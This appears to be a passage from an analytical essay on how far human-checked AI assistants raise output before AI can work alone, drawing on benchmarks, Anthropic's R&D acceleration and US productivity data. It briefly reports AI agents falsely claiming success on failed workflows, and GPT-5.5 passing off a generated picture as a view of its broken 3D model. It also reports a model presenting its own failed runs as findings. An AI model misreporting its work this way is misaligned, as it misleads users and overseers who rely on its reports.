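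Even if a car can wait briefly for help, though, providing that help is expensive. At California's rate of about four stops per hundred rides, 400,000 rides a week would produce 16,000 stops. If each took a minute of a helper's time, the stops would fill only about 2% of the hours that Waymo's helpers were on duty. The helpers have other duties, such as checking whether a car is clean and dealing with the police after a collision, and they also look at some questions that the car then settles itself. But Waymo presumably also pays people to be available so that someone can always answer within seconds.

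### Which office work resembles driving?

The history of driver assistance is a poor guide to what checked AI can save in work that can wait for review. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 95 feet in a second, so a person watching it has to catch a mistake almost as it happens. An investment brief can wait until tomorrow. An analyst can check ten in a row, skip the parts that software has already compared with the accounts, and take breaks without endangering anyone. She can also handle drafts from many AI agents, since she doesn't have to watch them write.

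Some office work is more like driving, depending mostly on whether a person can check the work before it takes effect and whether anyone can undo a mistake afterward.

| Work | Can a person check it first? | Can someone undo a mistake? | Resembles driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live phone call | No | Partly, with an apology or a correction | Yes |
| Trading within fractions of a second | No | Rarely | Yes |
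| Large bank transfer | Yes | Often not | Partly |
| Investment brief | Yes | Yes, until someone acts on it | No |
| Software with thorough tests | Yes, mostly by computer | Usually | No |

A supervisor who listens to each call an AI makes spends as long on it as a human caller would, so H/v is 1 again. The company saves labor only if it lets the AI talk unsupervised, perhaps with a person available to help when the AI asks, as Waymo does. It can review recordings later, but that only helps with future calls.

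Irreversible payments resemble driving only in that the firm can't check a sample afterward and correct the errors. But before approving a transfer, an employee can compare the amount and the recipient with an invoice in a minute, even if the AI spent an hour working out what the firm owed. A checked assistant can therefore save a lot of labor, as long as employees check payments before they are sent.

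We can't tell from a job's difficulty which group it belongs to. Liang separates how new a task is to the AI from how easily a computer can check the result. Inventing an algorithm is difficult, but if tests exist, the AI can keep trying until it passes them. Somebody still has to read a standard report, even though it is easy to write. Product strategy is new to the AI and hard to check, so people have to do much of the specifying and reviewing.

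Office work could also become more like driving as firms give AI more freedom to act. An agent that sends emails, changes customer records and deletes files as it goes can do damage at any step, so a person who wants to prevent this has to watch it work. Firms can avoid much of this problem by having the agent work on a copy of the records and save its emails as drafts. An employee can then review the whole job before any of it takes effect, which isn't possible with a car trip.

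## How much work can AI now finish without help?

A firm can use an AI that often fails, as long as the firm reviews each job before it takes effect. If the firm wants to stop reviewing, it has to know how often the AI gets a whole job right.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much work AI can finish without help. It contains 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on Upwork, had already completed, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs, games and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

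An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product without human help. Evaluators then compare it with the professional's version. The agent passes only if it fulfills the brief as well as the professional did and a reasonable client would accept the result, so it gets no partial credit for doing most of a project well.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), all fairly cheap ones. Scale AI, a data company that helped build the test, calculated that Manus would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of what all the projects cost. Among the failed submissions, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including videos cut short and empty folders.

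### From six projects to ninety-nine

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's comparisons, reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

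The best score has therefore doubled about every three months. That pace can't continue, because the score would pass 100% in another four months. The odds of success are easier to extrapolate because they have no upper limit. They rose from 1:39 in October 2025 to about 7:10 in November 2026, doubling roughly every two and a half months. If that continued, the best agent would succeed on 90% of projects in nine or ten months and on 99% about nine months later. This would be a rapid march of nines, and it assumes that no group of projects is much harder than the rest.

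Scores rose partly because the agents had a better setup. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with more than thirty professional programs. A second AI criticized each product as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. No person took part, so this still counts as unassisted work.

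But Fable 5 wasn't necessarily cheap, since it could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the professionals' average of $633. With the same budget, a success rate of 41.3% would lower the cost to about $360.

These figures don't include the work of checking which projects are acceptable. The Center for AI Safety tried to use an AI judge for this, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.3%, so at least 65% of the projects it approved were unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom as a view of its 3D model, which was malformed. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the model.

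A client who hired Fable 5.2 today would still have to inspect everything it delivered, because nearly three in five projects would be unacceptable. The test measures unassisted work, but at this success rate most clients would have to use the agent as a checked assistant.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks:

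- Rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch's growth model. Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions differed widely from the real model's.
- Write a newsletter article from a set of survey results. Claude Opus 4.5 produced something readable but stilted and inaccurate.
- Copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

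Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029.

Epoch then built a larger test, which gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against the requirements Epoch would expect an employee to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

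In November, Epoch published Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

AI completed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch chose them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch always removes the tasks that AI has mastered, it will keep finding that AI can't do any of those that remain.

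### What is partial credit worth?

Hong and colleagues write that "a 65% score is still a failed task." Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these products if an employee had submitted it. But a product that meets most of the requirements can still save a lot of time for someone willing to finish it.

Suppose a job has twenty requirements, and each takes a person half an hour to meet, so the job takes ten hours. Twenty is realistic for a large job. When Upwork tested AI on 322 real client jobs, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Suppose also that the AI's chance of meeting each requirement doesn't depend on whether it meets the others, and that a person needs an hour to check the result and half an hour to fix each failure.

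| Requirements the AI meets | Jobs with nothing to fix | Human time per job, with checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 83.2% | 2.5% | 2.7 hours |
| 91.2% | 16% | 1.9 hours |
| 95.7% | 41% | 1.4 hours |
| 99.5% | 90% | 1.1 hours |

The top three rows match the best Remote Labor Index scores from October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026. For someone who needs finished jobs, the AI in the top row would produce almost nothing usable, while the AI in the third row would produce sixteen times as many usable jobs. A person who checks and repairs the work would save 73% of their time with the first AI and 86% with the later one, so they would have had most of the benefit while AI was still failing nearly every job on the test.

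The example also shows how steady progress can look like a sudden leap on a strict test. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps. Such gradual improvement is compatible with the steep rise in the Remote Labor Index.

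However, partial credit is worth much less when mistakes are hard to separate from the rest of the work. Ho gave Claude about forty comments on its article over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he eventually thought he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A grader using a list of requirements might deduct only a few points for this, but someone would have to run the experiment again.

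Mistakes also do more damage when the AI doesn't report them. The software company Zapier tests agents on office workflows, and an agent passes only if it gets every required step right. In one analysis described in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agents wrongly reported success in 72% to 91% of their failures, depending on the model. A false report would matter little to someone who planned to check the work anyway, but someone who relied on it would send out bad work.

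### Why do the tests disagree so much?

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts on 84.9% of tasks in OpenAI's GDPval but passed only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, which compared the two tests soon after they came out, attributes such differences to the tasks' content and context.

Project length probably explains little of the gap between these two tests, even though the freelance projects take several times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a professional can do quickly. Length does predict difficulty within some fields, such as programming.

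The grading standards don't explain much either. In GDPval, an AI's draft loses if the expert's is better, even when both are good enough to use. In the Remote Labor Index, an AI's project can pass even if it is slightly less polished than the professional's, as long as it fulfills the brief and a client would accept it. The Index is more lenient in that respect but stricter in another, because in GDPval an AI can win with a product that no client would accept if the expert's is worse.

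The kind of product seems to matter most. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects require 3D models, technical drawings, animation or sound. An agent making these has to operate specialized software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. Mazeika and colleagues point out that earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, which AI already did relatively well. Their own test leaves out some of that work, such as back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the study's website.

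The tests also differ in how much information the request gives the AI. GDPval's requests supply all the necessary context. A freelance brief also contains enough information for a professional, but it can't specify everything that makes an advertisement look good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists and found that a design could satisfy every item and still be unprofessional. Epoch's tasks require models to find some of the context themselves. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style, it included far too much information.

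An investment brief is made of text and figures, so GDPval is probably a better guide to the quality of an AI's draft than the Remote Labor Index. Epoch's test is more relevant to whether the firm could send out the draft unchanged, because no request fully describes the firm's own standards.

### Are the tests too easy or too hard?

Employees have to remember what happened weeks ago, work with colleagues and adjust when the goal changes. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interacting with other people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on this index or on GDPval wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

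Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. Ho expects that if Claude became better at writing these questions, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions. He therefore doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do his three tasks. All these tests are too easy to show that a drop-in remote worker has arrived.

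In other ways the Remote Labor Index is harder than an ordinary job. A freelancer can usually ask the client a question, show a draft and make changes, but the agent can't. The people who supplied the projects had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. The test includes only projects that a professional completed successfully, so professionals would score 100% by definition, although real freelancers sometimes disappoint their clients. The agent also has to match specialists in 23 fields, which no employer would ask of one person. An AI could work alone as an investment analyst even if it couldn't animate an advertisement.

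The average score is a poor guide to when the first autonomous workers will appear, because an AI might pass nearly every project in one field and almost none in another. Results for each field would be more useful to employers, who could start with the work AI does best.

Firms could also avoid some of the demands that the tests leave out by dividing work into self-contained projects, as they do when they hire freelancers. An AI then wouldn't need to remember last month's work or know its colleagues. But employees would have to write the briefs, fit the finished pieces together and decide what to do when the goal changed, so the firm's output would still depend on their time.

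## Is AI research speeding up while people still check the work?

AI companies already divide much of their research into pieces that AI can do, while people choose the projects and judge the results. They use checked assistants more heavily than almost anyone else, so if such assistants can transform a field before AI works alone, AI research should be one of the first fields to change.

By speeding up research, checked assistants could also help produce better models sooner, including the autonomous worker, which no longer needs checking. A forecaster who assumes that research continues at its old pace would then predict too late a date for that milestone.

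### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered by Jinrongjie (2026), a Chinese financial news site. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude studied how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The rating scale, from Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration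 and AI-led work, to work that AI does entirely alone. At the AI-led level, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work entirely alone. The ratings call for some caution because they come from Claude models, and AI judges can be too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects.

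"Supervise" can also mean many things. Suppose an engineer used to spend half of an eight-hour day writing code and now spends the whole day reading it. She would have less than 11 minutes to read each batch of code that once took her four hours to write. She would be checking more than 22 people's worth of code, compared with 3.7 people's worth of work in GDPval. So unless much of the new code is padding, Anthropic's engineers can't be reading all of it as carefully as GDPval's graders read their documents. They presumably rely on automatic tests and AI reviewers, or leave some code unread. Claude is still a checked assistant where they trust the tests, but it is already working alone where no person or reliable tool checks the code.

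Anthropic monitors its AI agents. ITHome reports that one system checks actions before they take effect and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent. But these systems screen for dangerous behavior, so the figures are little evidence of how well people check the research.

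### How METR measured the pace

More code is useful to Anthropic only if it leads to better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the models are improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

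The public part of the assessment relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since.

| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
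| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If METR is right, Anthropic's models improved about as much in the past year as they previously did in two years. This finding applies to well-specified tasks that tests can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how far it extends to more complex work.

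The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the same index in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI developing its own successors. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built its model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. With public models alone, someone could still make that argument.

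Outsiders can't check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material seems to point the same way as the public estimate, since METR based its conclusions on both. In August, Anthropic had written in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document.

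METR thinks AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that bigger training runs don't explain it. But AI companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more of it as its researchers sped up. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

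software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If AI multiplies labor and the company multiplies its experiments by the same factor, AI accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% makes AI responsible for 44% of the acceleration. This correction is fair for estimating what AI could do with a fixed number of chips. It matters less to the question of whether checked assistants can speed up a field, because Anthropic would have had much less use for the extra chips without AI to set up the experiments.

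### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic's engineers produce 45 times as much code, yet its models improve only about twice as fast. Ordinary assumptions about research can account for most of the difference, even if having people check all that code causes no special delay.

METR's Thomas Kwa worked through part of the calculation when the increase in code was smaller. Kwa (2026), who was giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, starts from the fact that researchers do much besides coding. If coding used to take up a share β of their time, and they now produce M times as much code, then in a simple model

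researcher speedup = M^β

Anthropic reported 8 times as much code per contributor in the second quarter of 2026. If β is one half, that makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps only with code. At 45 times as much code, the same formula makes them 6.7 times as productive.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are 6.7 times as productive make software progress 2.8 times as fast if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. Besides gaining from better software, models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software progress has to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. That implies that software accounted for half to two-thirds of earlier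 progress.

| Step | Compared with before | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 45 times | Anthropic's count |
| Output per researcher | 6.7 times | Coding was half the job |
| Software progress | 2.8 times | Experiment computing grows at its usual rate |
| Progress of the models | 1.9 to 2.2 times | Software was half to two-thirds of earlier progress |

The result is very close to METR's estimate, partly by luck. The formula for researcher speedup assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other research work. Kwa found that this assumption hardly matters at 8 times the code but matters a lot at 45 times. In Kwa's more general model, researchers would be 3.7 times as productive if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work were 0.5, and 12 times as productive if it were 2.

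Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, too. Kwa cites an early-2025 METR experiment in which programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 25-fold, which makes researchers 5 times as productive and the models' progress 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. So adjusting for wordier code doesn't change the result very much.

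Code that works but isn't worth much could matter more. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. METR (2026), a survey of people who use AI at work, distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value because people who can do minor tasks very quickly will do more of them. Some of Anthropic's engineers also work on products, and better product code doesn't necessarily improve the next model.

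Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would at first have required Anthropic's researchers to be about 4 to 9 times as productive, and would now require perhaps 10 times, because people find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work. Being ten times as productive here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

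Anthropic's staff informally put their gain at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Kwa notes that programmers in the 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true speedup of that size very unlikely.

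These figures include checking, since reviewing code and results is part of the half of the job that isn't coding. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects faster coding to put more pressure on hardware and verification, and checking may well take up more of a researcher's day than it used to. But the gap between 45 and 2 isn't evidence of that, because we would expect a gap of about that size even if checking took no longer than before.

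### Engineering and research judgment

Choosing what to investigate is another part of research that more code doesn't speed up. In an April 2026 document about its model Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". The ratings in which Claude led 26% of the work came four months later, so AI may have taken on more of the judgment since that document.

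A better model can save people a lot of time on the engineering. In November, METR published a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Each person had eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. But METR had already chosen the goal, and the results were unusually easy to check by timing the script.

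### Is a doubling a lot or a little?

If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI research is strong evidence that assistance can matter before autonomy, because progress doubled while people still chose the directions and Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. Forecasters who wait for full automation can miss such a speedup. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic's safety policy now has a threshold based on the pace of progress instead, so an AI company can reach it with assistants alone. Cotra describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

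Someone who thinks human involvement is the bottleneck can accept all of this and reply that a doubling is small compared with what would follow if AI didn't need people. By the formulas above, if AI working alone multiplied research labor by 100 instead of 6.7, models would improve about seven to nine times as fast as before, instead of twice. That estimate is probably too high, because computing power for experiments would soon run short. But even half that speedup would be a much bigger change than the one METR measured.

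Human involvement could also make the doubling temporary. Cotra points out that ideas get harder to find, so research labor has to keep growing faster than it used to in order to sustain the new pace. Companies can't hire people that quickly, so the help from AI has to keep increasing. If checked assistants stopped adding more help, perhaps because researchers spent all day reviewing results, progress would gradually slow toward its old rate.

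So far there is little sign of that ceiling. In METR's pilot, a better model still saved people a lot of time, which wouldn't have happened if their share of the work had already set the limit. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this conclusion largely on trust.

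Most other fields will probably gain less from assistants than AI research has. A programmer can often test code in seconds, a company can measure a new model on hundreds of tasks overnight, and Anthropic's staff can use models that nobody outside the company has. A doubling in AI research doesn't imply a doubling in law or medicine, let alone in the growth of the whole economy.

This speedup could still affect how soon those fields get AI that works alone. If the remaining research would have taken ten years at the pace of 2024 and 2025, it would take five at twice that pace, and less if the acceleration continued. Mowshowitz quotes a much faster projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and got nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. Those figures cover only a few months, and the work that Claude doesn't yet lead may be the hardest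 to hand over. But even doubling the pace would bring autonomous workers several years sooner, and people would be checking AI's work for most of the time until then.

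## Does human checking explain why AI's measured effect on output is small?

AI research has reached about twice its earlier pace while people still check the work, but the wider US economy shows no similar speedup. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the same as the average since 1947. Human checking, which some people regard as the bottleneck, probably explains part of AI's small effect on output, but the limited use of AI seems to matter more for now.

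### What the figures show

Whether productivity growth has picked up at all depends on the comparison. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) compares recent growth with two earlier periods:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 (computer boom) | 3.3% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% |
| Recent years | 2.5% |

So productivity growth has risen by about one percentage point since the slow years. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar rise, from 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% since 2022. If AI were responsible, we would expect productivity to have risen most in the industries that use it most, but CSIS finds little support for a technological explanation in the pattern across industries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and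 colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, attribute the pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI and consider AI's effect small so far.

In July 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to growth in output per hour since 2019 (Feng, 2026). Output per hour grew by about 14% over that time, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. In November, Furman (2026) still called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

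An effect of that size would be hard to detect. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth during the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, largely because it had revised hours worked downward. Over six years, that revision adds about 1% to output per hour, twice Furman's estimate of AI's total contribution. Single quarters are even less informative. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the latest quarter, but growth over the whole year was 2.1%, so the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6%.

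Not everyone thinks the effect is still small. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, sees the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as a sign that a "harvest phase" has begun. By contrast, the economist Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

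Output per hour can also rise because firms are busy. A restaurant's staff serve more meals per hour on a Saturday than on a Monday, even with the same cooking methods. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* describes a series designed to remove such swings in how hard people and machines work. The series also subtracts the contribution of extra equipment. In May 2026, Frey cited growth of only 0.2% over a year on this measure. He called it labor productivity, but it is total factor productivity, so comparing it directly with the 2.1% would exaggerate how badly the economy is doing. Poleg, in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, charts the series to June 2026 and finds no sustained acceleration.

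### Building data centers is different from using AI

AI has clearly raised US output through spending on data centers, an effect that doesn't depend on how well AI works. American firms are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the equipment inside them. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP.

Most of that money pays for imports, so it doesn't add to US output. Furman assumes firms import three-quarters of what they buy with the extra spending, including almost all the computers. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%. Rising share prices have also made investors richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

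A data center adds to GDP while a firm is building it, even if nobody uses it. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show what checked assistants can do, and Furman's calculation excludes any productivity gains. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, he estimates that growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year, though AI would be just as useful as before.

### Drafts that someone has to certify

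In Social Europe, Frey begins explaining the small effect by comparing AI with the computer boom. He points out that a researcher who found a source online got the same information she would have found in a library. A spreadsheet could repeat a person's mistake, but it didn't make up arithmetic. Computers therefore saved time without creating much new work for whoever was responsible for the result.

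AI writes the analysis itself, and its mistakes can look plausible. Frey argues that in law, medicine or regulated finance, AI's output is a draft that an accountable person must certify, and that person needs much of the expertise AI was supposed to replace. He also expects mistakes to become more expensive as AI agents start to move money, file documents and change software. If so, firms could want more checking per job even as AI makes fewer errors, and the gains could stay small for longer than improvements in accuracy would suggest.

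Catalini, Hui and Wu turn a similar idea into a model with two costs. In simplified form,

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until errors show / reviewer's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of having AI do a task but doesn't change the cost of having a person verify the result. Experienced reviewers work faster but are paid more, so experience doesn't always lower the cost of verification. If a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

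A firm has reason to automate a task when AI costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when that costs less than its budget for checking. The share of tasks that meet both conditions is what Catalini and colleagues call the verifiable share. The two conditions divide all work into four zones:

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Can the firm afford to verify? | Example |
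|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Finding a proof that a computer can check |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing more code than anyone can afford to read |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Mentoring a future manager |

The first two examples come from the paper, and the other two are illustrations. A customer can easily see whether a pipe still leaks, but a firm may not know for years whether its mentoring worked.

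Suppose that AI is cheaper than people at 50% of tasks, and that firms can afford to verify 40%. If 30% of tasks meet both conditions, the verifiable share is 30% and another 20% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone. If computing then becomes so cheap that AI costs less than people at every task, the verifiable share rises only to 40%, while the runaway risk zone triples to 60%, so most of the tasks added are ones that firms can't afford to check.

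### What if firms skip the checks?

Frey cites Catalini and colleagues to support his argument, but their model has a different implication for the statistics. In the model, firms still use AI when checking is scarce. They use it even in the runaway risk zone, because they save money at once and other people bear much of the loss when something goes wrong.

The paper calls what they produce "counterfeit utility", work that looks valuable and isn't. The amount of AI labor that goes into it is

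wasted AI labor = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × total AI labor

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's work matches what people wanted. If firms use a thousand AI workers, verify 40% of their work and have an alignment of 0.9, then 60 of the thousand produce nothing of value. But a firm may still sell what those 60 produce, and GDP counts the sale. The paper compares this to the property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm kept overvaluing the houses it bought until the company's home-buying business collapsed in 2021.

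This is very different from the claim that output can't rise until AI can work autonomously. If firms skip the checks, measured output can rise long before AI is reliable, though its actual value may not. A forecaster would then expect GDP to rise early, but might expect living standards to rise later. AI's small measured effect on output fits Frey's account, in which people do check, better than it fits an economy that has stopped checking. It would also fit an economy in which firms skip the checks but don't use AI much yet.

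Firms probably check some AI output carefully and release some without full review. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that companies often release AI-generated code that nobody has fully reviewed. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for expert verification where failure is expensive for them, as in health care, finance and defense, and to cut back on it where the harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. Frey's examples come mostly from work where failure is expensive for the firm. If these accounts are right, AI should raise measured output first in lightly regulated work such as advertising, where we would also have the most reason to doubt the quality of the extra output.

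### Is the gain larger where checking is cheap?

If checking holds AI back, people should gain more from AI in work that is easy to check. Frey supports this with two studies. In a large study of customer support, an AI assistant made workers about 14% more productive on average. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI. Frey attributes the difference to checking, because support answers are standardized and easy to judge, while changes to a complicated program are harder to verify.

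More recent results seem to fit the pattern:

| Work | How people check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems in mathematics, 2026 | Often by computer, in Lean | Dozens solved within months |
| Making a training script faster, METR pilot, 2026 | By timing the script | 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one |
| Customer support | By judging standardized answers | 14% more productive |
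| Programmers' own projects, METR trial, 2025 | By reading and testing the code | 19% slower |

However, the work in the top two rows also used much better AI. METR's 2026 pilot compared one model with another, not with working without AI, so it can't show whether AI would still slow down the programmers in the earlier trial. But the results suggest that the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to what programmers can do with current models.

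In the customer-support study, novices gained much more than average and the most experienced workers gained little. This is hard to explain by checking, since experienced people should be the fastest checkers. Perhaps the AI had little to teach them, or they were already so fast that they had less time to save. In METR's trial, programmers spent time not only reviewing the AI's work but also writing prompts, waiting and correcting its mistakes. A firm that stopped reviewing would still spend time on prompts and waiting.

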